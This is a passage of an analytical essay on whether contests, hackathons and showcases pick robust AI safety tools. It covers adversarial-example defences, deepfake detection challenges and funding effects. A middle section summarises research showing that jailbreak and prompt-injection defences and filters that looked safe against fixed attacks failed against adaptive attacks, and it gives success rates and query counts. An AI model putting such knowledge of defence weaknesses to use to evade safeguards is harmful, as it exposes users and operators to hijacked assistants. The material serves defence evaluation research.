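| iyswim's random resizing | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0.0% |

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, also reduced accuracy with TSAIL's cleaner to 0%, using existing techniques. Their attack and that of Uesato and colleagues changed the images much less than the contest allowed, so extra distortion does not explain the drop.

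Researchers re-tested the third-placed defence less stringently, using only attacks built on other models. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports an average success rate of 73.0% against the top three defences and the official baselines, compared with 66.4% for the contest's best attack. A year later, *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports an average of 90.3% against the top three and three newer defences. That average means the third-placed defence failed at least 42% of the time, even if the other five failed every time.

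The re-tests with full access examined only each team's main idea, not the whole entry. TSAIL had averaged four classifiers, and iyswim had combined its resizing with a specially trained network. The attackers in the re-tests also had information that attackers in the contest did not. Uesato and colleagues credit the contest with driving progress against attackers who don't know which defence they face, and TSAIL won fairly under the contest's rules.

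Athalye and Carlini reply that security against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence is not useful, because any serious attacker will consider that there may be one. They add that, in their experience, defences that fail against attackers with full access tend to fail against those with limited access too. I find their first point hard to dispute for a safety tool, and later results obtained without full access partly support the second.

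None of these studies re-tested Moraes's entry, so they show that the winners were fragile without showing that the contest passed over something better.

Clearer evidence of a wrong ranking comes from published defences. Athalye et al. and Uesato et al. re-tested several of these on small images, with the same limit on how much an attacker could change each image.

| Defence | Accuracy against earlier attacks | Accuracy against stronger attacks |
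|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 75% | 10% or less |
| Adversarial training alone | 47% | 47% |

Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacks made against it. It looked by far the worst of the three on the earlier attacks (middle column) but turned out to be the best, so anyone choosing by those earlier results would have picked a weaker defence.

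### Twelve defences for language models

The same thing has happened in research on language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), later published at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its rules, and in a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user.

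The twelve defences covered four approaches: careful instructions to the model, extra training, separate filters, and checks that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know. For each defence, the researchers largely kept the original test but replaced its fixed attacks with automated attacks that could adapt to the defence's responses. They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to beat some of the defences by hand.

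For most of the twelve defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. For MetaSecAlign, a specially trained model, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. In the 29 test cases that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%.

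The most detailed results come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI assistants. These are the figures for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with various defences added.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
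| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Testing with the fixed attack badly overstated how safe these seven defences were, but it ranked them fairly well. The two defences that the fixed attack never beat also held up best against adaptive attacks, and the rank correlation across all seven is about 0.74. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector 10% stronger on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. That may be true of small differences, but the large differences in this table partly persisted under adaptive attacks.

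With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack was useless for ranking defences because it never succeeded, even when there was no defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence.

The choice of defences also affects the headline result. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the assistant plans its actions before reading any untrusted material, because their attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen tasks. They note that such designs suit only some tasks and make an assistant less useful. Still, "twelve out of twelve" covers only the kinds of defence they chose to attack, which did not include some of the strongest candidates. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a way to test these newer designs and leaves open whether they can resist strong adaptive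 attacks.

### Are contests to blame?

Most of the twelve defences came from research papers, and a few were company products. None had become known through a weekend of judging. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had likewise examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, another leading conference, and got past six completely and a seventh partly. The researchers who built those defences had months to work and faced expert reviewers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, Kurakin, Goodfellow and their colleagues warned that other researchers quickly show most proposed defences to be wrong.

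The main fault is testing against fixed attacks, which both papers and contests do. A funder who relied on conference papers instead of the NIPS contest would also have found many fragile defences. The contest may even have been the better guide, because its attackers were independent and its organisers published the minimum scores.

The charge against short events survives in a narrower form. The authors of a paper can spend another month attacking their own defence, or wait while others do, but an event that announces its winner on Sunday cannot. Compared with ordinary published tests, a contest with fixed attacks is not obviously biased. Compared with adaptive testing, it is likely to favour defences whose weaknesses are hard to find quickly. (Organisers can also pay people to attack the entries, as Nasr and colleagues did.)

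Adaptive testing is feasible and can distinguish strong defences from weak ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups for keeping secrets, using an automated attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary software to check each answer before the user saw it. Like the assistant with no permission to send email, this set-up does not depend on the model's judgement. However, a known secret is easier to spot in an answer than most kinds of harm.

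However, the value of an adaptive test depends on the strength of its attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that fixed attacks on a small model succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and adaptive attacks 41.8%. In its tests, PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign let through at most 50% of attacks, compared with between 71% and 96% in the main results of Nasr and colleagues. The models and tasks differed, but weaker attackers may also explain part of the gap. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its attacker up to ten rounds. In the Gemini tests, stopping after ten queries would have missed more than half of the successful attacks, even with no defence in place.

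### Raising the attacker's costs

A defence that eventually fails can still be better than none, because it may make attacks too slow or expensive to be worth trying.

Athalye and colleagues reject a simple version of this argument. They say a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes a second. Nasr and colleagues similarly tested whether defences could be broken, not how hard it was, and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. That is a sensible standard for a claim of security, but it leaves open what resources an attack requires.

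By their counts, PIGuard raised the median number of queries per successful attack from 13 to 46. At an assumed ten cents a query, the cost of a successful attack rises from $1.30 to $4.60, which would hardly deter anyone. But suppose each failed attempt carries a 5% chance that someone notices and blocks the attacker. The chance of getting through 12 failures unnoticed is 54%, while the chance of getting through 45 is 10%. PIGuard's value could then depend mostly on whether someone is monitoring for failed attacks.

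The published medians also leave out every case where the search stopped at 800 queries without succeeding, so they understate how many queries an attack typically needs. With GPT-5 Mini and Spotlighting, the median over the successful cases was 73.5 queries, but only 47% of cases succeeded, so the median over all cases must be above 800.

Results from the human contest vary widely. On one task, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. On another, the share was 9.3% against Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and 23.8% with PromptGuard added. The increase probably arose because different people took part or because participants reused what they had learned on the undefended version, not because the filter made the model easier to attack. Each comparison used a single task, so neither result is a reliable measure of how much harder the defence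 makes attacks.

Reuse matters even more outside a contest. If an attacker spends *C* to find a message that works, sends it to *m* people, and gains *V* from each with probability *p*, the attack pays when

*m* × *p* × *V* > *C*

Tripling *C* makes little difference when *m* is in the thousands, but it matters much more when the attacker needs a new message for every victim. An attacker with their own copy of the product can also practise on it without anyone noticing the failed attempts.

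To show that a beatable defence is worthwhile, its builders would have to measure how much attackers spend per successful attack, including what they spend on failed attempts, with and without the defence. They would also need to measure how often a working attack also works on other victims, how likely attackers are to get caught while searching for one, and how much the defence hinders honest users. With PIGuard, the assistant completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

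Some researchers now report results for attackers with different budgets. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget. A buyer who saw only the first figure would have thought the model much safer than a buyer who saw only the second.

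## Hackathons and showcases: what judges can see

Software scored the contests described so far, so every entry at least faced the same test. At a hackathon or showcase, people pick the winners, usually after a short talk, a written description and a live run of the tool. Human judges can notice things a score leaves out, such as whether a police officer could understand a detector's output, but the team decides most of what the judges see.

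### Five pictures on a stage

The three students with the deepfake detector begin with a talk about which problem they chose and how they think about it, and the judges can ask questions. A student who can't say which pictures fool the detector has probably not looked for any. The talk is therefore decent evidence about the students, but much weaker about the detector.

In the live run, the students show the detector five pictures, and it gets all five right. This would be informative if the judges had drawn the pictures at random from a large collection. A detector that is right 90% of the time gets five out of five in 59% of attempts, while one that is right 60% of the time does so in 8%. A perfect score would therefore be more than seven times as likely from the better detector.

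But suppose the students tried 20 pictures the night before and kept five that worked. Even the 60% detector will almost certainly get at least five of 20 right. Both detectors pass, and the judges can't tell from the demo which one they are watching.

Letting the judges choose the pictures would fix that problem but would not reveal rare errors. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine pictures has a 60% chance of classifying ten of them correctly in a row. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1%, the judges would have to see the detector classify about 300 genuine pictures without a false flag.

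In *Theatre of Use* (2009), Wally Smith, who studies how people use computers, analysed technology demonstrations as staged performances in which the presenter acts out somebody's use of the product. He applied frame analysis, the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of how people work out what kind of activity they are taking part in.

If the students act out a scene in which a newsroom editor checks a reader's photograph, the judges can see how long an answer takes and whether an editor would know what to do with a score of 0.7. Both are useful to know, and none of the leaderboards in earlier sections measured them. However, the students also choose the forged picture, and they always choose one that the detector can catch.

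The write-up can cover what a stage demonstration can't, such as results on thousands of images or a list of known failures. Kaggle's hackathons depend heavily on write-ups, and Google's *Now anyone can host a global AI challenge* lists them, along with a project gallery, among the tools it gives to hosts. But the claims in a write-up are hard to check. At a recent hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, teams had 48 hours to produce a report of four to eight pages, and 216 reports came in. One person spending 20 minutes on each would need 72 hours to read them all, without rerunning any experiments. When judges have so little time, a team that reports its failures can easily look worse than a team that never searched for any.

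Some properties of a safety tool don't show up in anything judges see. They cannot see whether a detector will go out of date over six months. A judge with time for four or five prompts also cannot tell much about a chatbot's defences, and might not even learn whether it has any. Even the automated attacker that Nasr and colleagues used typically needed more than ten queries to beat an undefended model.

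### What published criteria reward

Teams read the judging criteria before they decide how to spend their time. At a Singapore hackathon for game-playing AI agents, AI Tinkerers, which organises events for developers, offered 40 points for originality and innovation, with top marks for a groundbreaking concept. Rewarding originality makes sense at an event meant to produce ideas, but it puts dull, reliable safety tools at a disadvantage. An AI assistant that is safe because it has no permission to send email would score poorly on originality, since limiting a program's permissions is one of the oldest ideas in computer security.

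Other criteria come closer to requiring robustness. *The Frontier AI Data Scientist Challenge*, a contest run by the company Turing for building tests of AI, tells entrants to use real data and avoid narrow tasks whose results won't generalise. Its judges consider creativity, organisation, and the quality of the evaluation. Evaluation quality includes rigour in measuring limitations, so a team can gain marks by finding where its own work fails.

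ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* goes further. It rewards papers about programs entered in a contest of abstract reasoning puzzles, and one of its six criteria is universality, meaning whether the method would work on similar problems outside the contest. Each paper must also have a working entry on Kaggle, whose score counts towards the result. Judges still have to assess universality by reading the paper, because the leaderboard only covers the contest's own puzzles.

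Three sets of criteria are too few to show what hackathons usually reward, but they do show that hackathon criteria can include robustness. Robustness is easy to ask for, however, and judges who don't test it may reward teams that write about it well.

### The 2024 showcase at a nightclub

The UK government's Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2024 held its showcase before most of its testing. The organisers included the Home Office, the Alan Turing Institute and the Accelerated Capability Environment, a government unit that connects public bodies with technology suppliers. They presented five problems at a briefing attended by more than 150 people, then gave teams eight weeks and access to a platform holding about two million real and synthetic items. According to *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, a government case study, the organisers received 17 submissions and chose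 six teams to demonstrate their ideas.

The demonstrations took place on 17 July at the Ministry of Sound, a London nightclub. The Accelerated Capability Environment's *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024) describes an audience of over 200 from ministries, the regulator Ofcom, policing and national security. The event included keynote speeches, and a minister appointed eight days earlier visited several of the teams. The account gives no error rates for any of the tools.

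The Home Office's chief scientific adviser told the audience that the showcase was only a first step, and the organisers sent solutions from four of the six teams on to benchmark tests and user trials. Without that follow-up, the event would have been a good example of the problem that critics describe. Some of the four teams' solutions were existing products and others were early prototypes, so the event partly served to find tools that suppliers had already built.

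The order of the stages still matters, because later tests can only find the best of the tools that reach them. If the organisers had learned nothing about robustness from the earlier rounds, the chance that the four survivors included the most robust entry would have been 4 in 17, or about 24%. The real chance was probably higher, because the organisers could have used the platform's test data in choosing, and the judges presumably had some idea of what would work. The calculation also treats the 17 entries as rivals, although they addressed different problems, from child abuse images to faked audio.

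The organisers concluded that carefully prepared data had been critical to making progress in the time available, and their main regret was that the dataset was not closer to real operations. Even two million items of the wrong material only give a more precise measure of performance on that material. When ACE later worked on EVITA, a government tool for detecting AI-generated content, it built a smaller reference set for testing instead of aiming for volume.

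The case study reports that police officers may face up to a million child abuse images on a single seized phone. A detector that wrongly labelled 1% of a million genuine photographs as AI-generated would mislabel 10,000, and officers might stop looking for the real children in them. In a demonstration with ten genuine photographs, the same detector would have about a 90% chance of labelling all ten correctly.

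### Four days of live scenarios

The next round, in January 2026, took more of the choice away from the teams. Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on* reports that it combined benchmark testing with a four-day live event at Microsoft's London offices. Sixteen teams worked through five scenarios, each with its own dataset, which the organisers released at different moments. (ACE counted more than 450 people over the four days, while the government's announcement counted more than 350 participants.)

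The announcement, *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, lists the scenarios as victim identification, election security, organised crime, impersonation and fraudulent documents. Teams had to recognise partly manipulated material as well as complete fakes, which was sensible because video detectors had done badly on partly manipulated clips in earlier tests.

A team that doesn't know what material it will be given can't rehearse with five pictures its tool handles correctly. The format's weakness is that it tests people and tools together. A skilled analyst can make up for a poor detector by tracing a video to its source, and a tired one can misread a good detector's output. Testing them together is closer to how police work is done, but a buyer choosing software would need to separate their effects, for example by giving the same analysts different tools. The benchmark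 half of the challenge could help, although the official accounts leave out the scores.

Four days is also too short to show how well a detector works once forgers learn about it. In February 2026 the government announced a more permanent arrangement, an evaluation framework that will test detection tools against problems such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse, and identify where they fail. It then intends to use the framework to set expectations for industry. Biometric Update compares the idea to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's testing of facial age estimation, in which suppliers take a common test that isn't tied to an event.

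### A hackathon for building tests of AI

In March 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle opened a hackathon for designing tests of AI models. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* asked for ways to measure five mental abilities: learning, attention, social cognition, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition, which is awareness of one's own thinking. Entrants had a month to submit, far longer than at most hackathons. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each of the five tracks and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

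Judges can check fairly easily whether such a test runs, but establishing whether it measures planning or metacognition is much harder because that question has no hidden answer key.

In *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, one entrant, Lothian, describes a test in which models schedule employees' shifts. Ordinary optimisation software can calculate the best possible schedule, so anyone can check a model's score from 0 to 100, which makes part of the judges' job easier. The average score fell from 81.5 on small schedules to 28.6 on large ones. These results are solid evidence about scheduling shifts, but it would take further evidence to show that a model that does badly on this test will also plan badly elsewhere.

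Turn Bench, a set of simple games whose conditions can change partway through, won a prize in the executive functions track. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by Turn Bench co-author zxsimon, describes a failure that a judge can understand in seconds. A small Claude model spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time, called this a critical mistake, and then kept building.

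The same author argues that a good test should either closely match how people will use a model or give stable results when the prompts and context change, then admits that "Turn Bench achieves neither". This is the clearest evidence here that judges may reward a test without knowing whether its results carry over. The judges may still have chosen well, since the hackathon invited new designs and the losing entries may have had the same gaps.

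### The complaint about a $25,000 prize

A critic on the technology forum Hacker News called the winner of one of the four grand prizes "blatant AI slop". The critic had posted a long analysis on Kaggle and said they had spent two and a half days examining the entry. The forum's moderators replaced the title of the critic's post with a milder one about inconsistencies in the evaluation and the choice of winners.

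One commenter identified the paper attached to the entry as *MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and Illueca-Fernandez, 2026), which describes a test of metacognition by researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm. The test's PyPI page, *Behavioral metacognition benchmark under genuine inter-model disagreement*, mentions a Kaggle-compatible mode and a dataset on Kaggle, which is consistent with the identification but doesn't confirm it.

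The discussion did not settle the complaint. Several people guessed that AI had judged the entries. Another quoted a Kaggle commenter, not identified as an organiser, who was not worried about a few mistakes as long as the winning entries had value. One participant asked who should have won instead, which was the most useful question. The judges may have picked the best of a weak field if the other entries had similar faults, but the complaint is much stronger if a sound entry lost.

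MEDLEY-BENCH would be difficult to judge, partly because of how the test works. The project page by ki-smile describes 130 problems in fields such as medical diagnosis and code review. A model first answers alone, then reviews its own answer, and finally sees the opinions of eight other AI "analysts" and may revise again. The test scores whether the model changes its confidence for good reasons or simply follows the majority. Fixed rules determine about three quarters of the score, and other language models determine the rest.

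Language models also did most of the construction. They proposed the problems and supplied the analysts' opinions, and three more models checked the 650 claims the scoring depends on. The stated agreement rate was 79%. If that means all three gave the same verdict on 79% of the claims, their verdicts differed on about 136. The page presents the lack of human annotation as an advantage, because 50 new problems cost only about $15.

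The team chose this method openly, and using it does not make the test careless. Their safeguards included never letting a model judge its own family and adding 30 problems with known answers to catch models that give in to a wrong majority. But to check the answer key, a judge would need experts in several fields, and at five minutes a claim, the 650 claims would take one person 54 hours. Judges can assess a polished report and a working program much more quickly, but AI has made both easy to produce, so they are now weaker evidence of how much care went into an entry.

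For its next hackathon, Google asked for entries that were easier to verify. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) introduces 544 prompts for testing whether models answer simple questions reliably. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the accompanying three-week contest offers $50,000 for tasks that leading models still fail. An organiser can run a proposed task and see whether the models fail.

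One run of a task is not enough to show that a model has a real weakness. If a model fails a task 1% of the time, an entrant who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of catching at least one failure, and that failure will look convincing in a write-up. Repeating each task many times would separate chance failures from real weaknesses and would take little human effort.

### What becomes of the projects

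A winning prototype does little harm or good if nobody works on it after the event. Alexander Nolte, Irene-Angelica Chounta and James Herbsleb studied whether teams continue their projects in *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (2020), a large statistical study of events in many fields. They found that a considerable number of teams did, but that different factors were associated with short-term and long-term continuation.

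Hackathon projects were more likely to continue in the short term if they had won or if the team had done technical preparation beforehand. Long-term continuation was associated instead with a mix of skills in the team, skills that matched the project's technology, and an intention to reach more users. Teams that worked intensively just after the event were less likely to continue for long. On this evidence, winning a prize is a poor predictor of which projects will last.

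The study did not examine safety tools, and code activity is an imperfect measure of whether a project has survived. A team may move its work to a private company, or keep editing a program that nobody uses. The association between winning and continued activity may exist because winning encourages teams to carry on, or because judges pick teams that would have carried on anyway.

Code can also remain in use after its project ends. *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code* (2021), by Ahmed Imam, Tapajit Dey and colleagues, traced files from 22,183 hackathon projects. Only about 9% of the distinct file versions in those projects were created during the event. Other projects later reused roughly a third of these new files.

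The first figure matters to judges because, when two teams show detectors built mostly from existing code, much of the difference on stage may come from which public model each team downloaded. The second figure is more favourable to hackathons than the common picture of abandoned prototypes. Reuse is still a modest achievement, since the reused file may contain a few routine functions unrelated to how well the tool worked.

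### Finding people

Many organisers run hackathons to find people, which is a good answer to much of this criticism because a fragile prototype doesn't defeat that purpose. Someone new to AI safety can try it for a weekend, meet people who work on it, and find out whether they like it. A judge who talks to a team for ten minutes learns more about its members than about their software, which helps when looking for talent, even though it is a drawback when choosing a tool.

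At Georgia Tech, a student group added an AI safety track to a general hackathon with about 350 participants. Yixiong, who helps lead the group, reports that 16 teams entered the track and that six of the projects were solid. The others were mostly noise, because teams could submit the same project to any number of tracks. The track yielded few tools, but most of the people behind the solid projects were new to AI safety, and Yixiong estimates that about 20 participants engaged with the subject in some depth and another 100 more lightly.

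Yixiong argues that a general hackathon reaches people who would never sign up for one about safety. A specialised event would probably have attracted better projects from people who were already interested, so the entries were weak partly because the event reached newcomers.

Hackathons can be cheap to run. A site in Bogotá for Apart Research's 48-hour event spent about $3,430, including meals and a rented house, to host 33 people. Twenty-five of them submitted a total of 11 reports, and most had never done AI safety research. Two of the reports were among the event's six winners across all sites. The direct cost was about $104 a person, or $310 a report, excluding the organiser's unpaid time and the prizes and judging that Apart paid for centrally.

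If one of the 33 went on to a career in the field that they would not otherwise have had, $3,430 would be a bargain. Whether anyone will is unknown, and it would be hard to tell whether the event made the difference, because the 179 people keen enough to apply might have entered the field anyway, perhaps through a course. Organisers could learn a lot by following accepted and rejected applicants for a few years, particularly if they filled some places by lottery.

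Hackathons can also collect useful knowledge from their participants. In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Kang, of Kaggle, argued that outside contributors know things a laboratory cannot supply, and used the DeepMind hackathon as an example. A nurse or a fraud investigator may think of a failure that no AI researcher would have tested for. The idea can be useful even if the entry is poor, provided somebody rebuilds the entry properly.

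The argument that events help to find people applies less well when organisers use them to compare products. *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, another UK government case study, says that the January 2026 event "helped assess a range of UK and international based solution-providers". Those companies already have their staff, and the government needs to know how often their detectors are wrong.

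## Whether funding follows the demonstration

Fragile winning tools would do little harm if nobody funded or copied them, so the argument against short events depends on its fourth step, that builders and funders act on the results. Prize money might pay for more work on the winning tool, and news of the win might persuade other funders to support it. A contest might also change which problems people work on, including people who never enter.

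Prizes at AI safety hackathons are usually too small to pay for much. In 2023 Apart Research asked donors for $50,000 to run five hackathons, including $10,000 for prizes. That is $2,000 per event, shared among several teams. A win can still be worth far more than the prize if investors notice it.

### Just above and just below the line

The best evidence that funding follows the demonstration comes from business contests. *Reducing Information Frictions in Venture Capital* (Howell, 2017) compares companies that judges ranked just above the cutoff for winning a round with companies just below it. These companies are nearly equal in quality, which a fair comparison requires. The judges scored them independently and the organisers averaged the scores, so no single judge could easily push a favourite above the cutoff.

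The study covers 87 contests in 17 US states and 4,328 young companies, each of which pitched for 5 to 15 minutes. Of these companies, 24% later raised money from private investors. Winning a round increased a company's chance of doing so by 9 to 13 percentage points, after allowing for any cash prize. When Howell compared only the lowest-ranked winner with the highest-ranked loser, the difference was 16 points.

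Prize money mattered much less. An extra $10,000 was associated with a gain of about one percentage point, and in final rounds it made no difference. Companies that won a final round without receiving any cash gained 17 points.

Investors seem to respond to the word "winner". The organisers usually published the winners' names but kept the ranks secret, so an investor could not tell a company that had barely won from one that had come first. Software and internet companies accounted for most of the effect, which makes it more likely that the same happens with safety tools.

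The effect of winning is better established than its explanation. Howell's *Learning from Feedback* (2017), an earlier draft, called the benefit of winning "inconsistent with certification" and argued that contests help founders learn. The later version argues for certification, meaning that a win signals a company's quality to people who cannot judge it themselves. If founders mainly learned from the contest, investors might be responding to better companies rather than to the win itself.

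Contacts may also affect who gets funded. Howell and Nanda (2019), in *Networking Frictions in Venture Capital, and the Gender Gap in Entrepreneurship*, used random differences in how many investors sat on the judging panels at Harvard Business School's contest. Meeting more investors raised men's chances of later founding an investor-backed company much more than women's. Because the differences were random, they were unrelated to the quality of the products.

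### What the judges could predict

Howell also found that judges' rankings predicted companies' later success, which counts in favor of contests. Among the losers, ranking a tenth of the field higher was associated with a 1.8-percentage-point higher chance of raising money later. Ranks still predicted success in contests where the companies never learned them, so encouragement can't be the whole reason. The judges' scores for the team best predicted early success, but only their scores for the product or technology predicted an eventual sale or stock-market listing.

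By contrast, Howell found that reviewers' rankings of applicants for US Department of Energy grants did not predict how the applicants would do. This is some of the best evidence that a contest can choose better than ordinary grant review. The comparison is imperfect because nearly half of the contest judges were investors, while the grant reviewers were government officials.

Howell measured commercial success through funding, survival, staff numbers and company sales. Investors ought to be good at predicting what other investors will like, but none of these outcomes measures how often a deepfake detector is wrong. A company could grow for years selling a fragile detector if its customers rarely found out about the fakes it missed.

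Winning also raised a company's chance of having at least ten employees by about 5 percentage points, from an average of 20%. Part of past winners' growth therefore comes from the award itself, so an organiser can't cite all of it as proof of good judging.

### A pitch contest for security companies

Some AI security tools reach investors through a contest much like the ones Howell studied. The RSAC cybersecurity conference in San Francisco has run its Innovation Sandbox for over 20 years. Ten finalists each pitch for three minutes and then answer questions. RSAC lists Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, among its past finalists. Geordie AI won in 2026. According to Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* (2026), its product finds the AI agents running inside a company and maps what they can do.

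Forrester's *RSAC Conference 2025* (2025) reports that since 2025 each of the ten finalists has received a $5 million investment from Crosspoint Capital, which owns the conference. The organisers choose the finalists from hundreds of submissions before anyone goes on stage, so the three-minute presentations determine only who gets the title and whatever follows from it.

S&P Global says the judges choose the companies "best poised for market success". A company with a fragile product that sells well would meet that standard.

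Reality Defender won the RSAC Innovation Sandbox contest in 2024. That October, it announced that it had expanded a funding round to $33 million, and put the win at the top of the announcement (Reality Defender, 2024). In *How Winning the RSAC Innovation Sandbox Contest Changed Reality Defender’s Trajectory*, the company's Ben Colman calls the contest a "launchpad for growth". The contest may well have helped, but the company already had well-known investors, including the one that had led the original round. The companies in Howell's study were probably less established, so her estimate may be too high for a case like this.

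### Prizes and the choice of problem

A contest can influence inventors before anyone wins it. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) studied the Royal Agricultural Society of England's prizes for farm machinery from 1839 to 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and tools over that period, and the Society made 1,986 awards. It announced most prizes a year in advance, which gave inventors time to respond.

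Each extra medal on offer in a category drew roughly 12% more entries, while doubling the prize money drew roughly 7% more. The prize money covered only about a third of the price of one winning machine, but winners could advertise the Society's approval. As in Howell's contests, that approval seems to have been worth more than the money.

Brunt and colleagues also counted patents, because more entries need not mean more inventions. The counts could mislead if the Society offered prizes in fields where people were already inventing a lot, but from 1856 to 1872 it rotated the prizes through three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule. In those years, a gold medal was associated with 12 to 16% more patents in its category. The effect on patents that owners later paid to renew looked larger, at 23%, but weakened when the researchers accounted for cash prizes. Over the whole century, they found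 no clear effect on patents.

The charge against short events depends partly on whether the prizes created new work or pulled inventors away from other work. Of the 454 people who entered more than once during the rotation, 95 changed category, and Brunt and colleagues found no clear sign that prizes caused the moves. In their working paper, they concluded that redirection could not explain the increase in patents. They were more cautious in the abstract of the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), where they wrote that the boost "can only be partly explained" by redirection, which means redirection accounts for some of it. With only 95 people changing category, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some inventors may also have held back their machines until the right year for a prize.

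If prizes mostly create new work, a deepfake contest could produce fifty fragile detectors without reducing the number of robust ones. The fragile share would rise, but that would do harm only if buyers and funders couldn't tell fragile detectors from robust ones.

The Society's judges also tested machines in working fields. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for sheaf-binding machines because none of the entries worked well enough, and a year later they gave it to an improved machine. Inventors who wanted the medal had to build something that worked on a farm. A contest judged on pitches may attract as much effort, but entrants will put some of that effort into their pitches.

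Sponsors also use contests to steer AI safety work. Apart Research lets partner organisations commission hackathons on subjects they care about, and one such project produced hundreds of tasks for METR, which tests the abilities of AI models. Nobody seems to have measured what the participants would have worked on otherwise.

### What AI safety grantmakers ask for

Large AI safety grants mostly start with a written proposal, so a good demonstration has little direct influence on them. Open Philanthropy's (now Coefficient Giving's) *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical research. Applicants first sent 300 words, and those who advanced then sent a research plan, a timeline and a budget. Small grants usually required only these and a short video call. The foundation did not require a prototype, but it called attacks by a separate team "necessary" for making AI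 systems reliable and gave high priority to research on finding such attacks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a similar process for its Alignment Project. According to AISI's *How to apply*, reviewers considered whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce something usable, and whether the team could deliver it. AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One of the funded projects applies the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI. Such a project seems very unlikely to win a hackathon, so its funding is some evidence against the claim that demonstrations have tilted the whole field.

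Written review also has biases. AISI wanted proposals to go beyond incremental improvements, which disadvantages dull, reliable tools just as a hackathon's marks for originality do. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a programme that considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because the organisation has limited capacity to evaluate applications. That probably keeps out many weak proposals, along with some good ones from people the experts don't know.

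The funding call closest to safety tools was Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on forecasting and sound reasoning, which covered fact-checking programs among other things. It favoured applicants who had built or marketed products with a large user base, or who had evidence of demand from people who make important decisions. Both are reasonable signs that a team can get people to use a tool. But people may like a fact-checker because it is quick and sounds confident, and keep using it without noticing its mistakes.

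Event results can still reach these funders through applicants' track records. Esben Kran, who co-founded Apart, told donors that participants consistently use their hackathon projects in applications to other programmes. One team in Brazil won an honorary prize, and its leader then used the project to get into a research fellowship. Reviewers of such applications see the prize but usually can't tell what the judges tested.

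Small funders also sometimes rely on one another's judgement. The donors to Apart's 2023 appeal used Manifund, a website where regrantors give away money on behalf of larger donors. Renan Araujo, who had run one of Apart's hackathons, supported the appeal because Apart helped to find talent. He wanted somebody more technical to assess the projects, though he didn't consider their quality the main point. A second regrantor wrote that he was "mostly deferring" to Araujo, and a third had heard good things about Kran. Relying on others in this way is a sensible way to save time on grants of a few thousand dollars, but it means that support from three donors is little stronger as evidence than support from one.

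### From a weekend to a company

Some hackathon participants have later received grants or founded organisations. Apart Research reports that one of its teams received £60,000 in research grants from AISI. Cameron Tice, who credits an Apart hackathon with changing his life, founded Geodesic Research, which studies the written reasoning of AI models. Zainab Ali Majid founded the company Asymmetric Security after an Apart fellowship.

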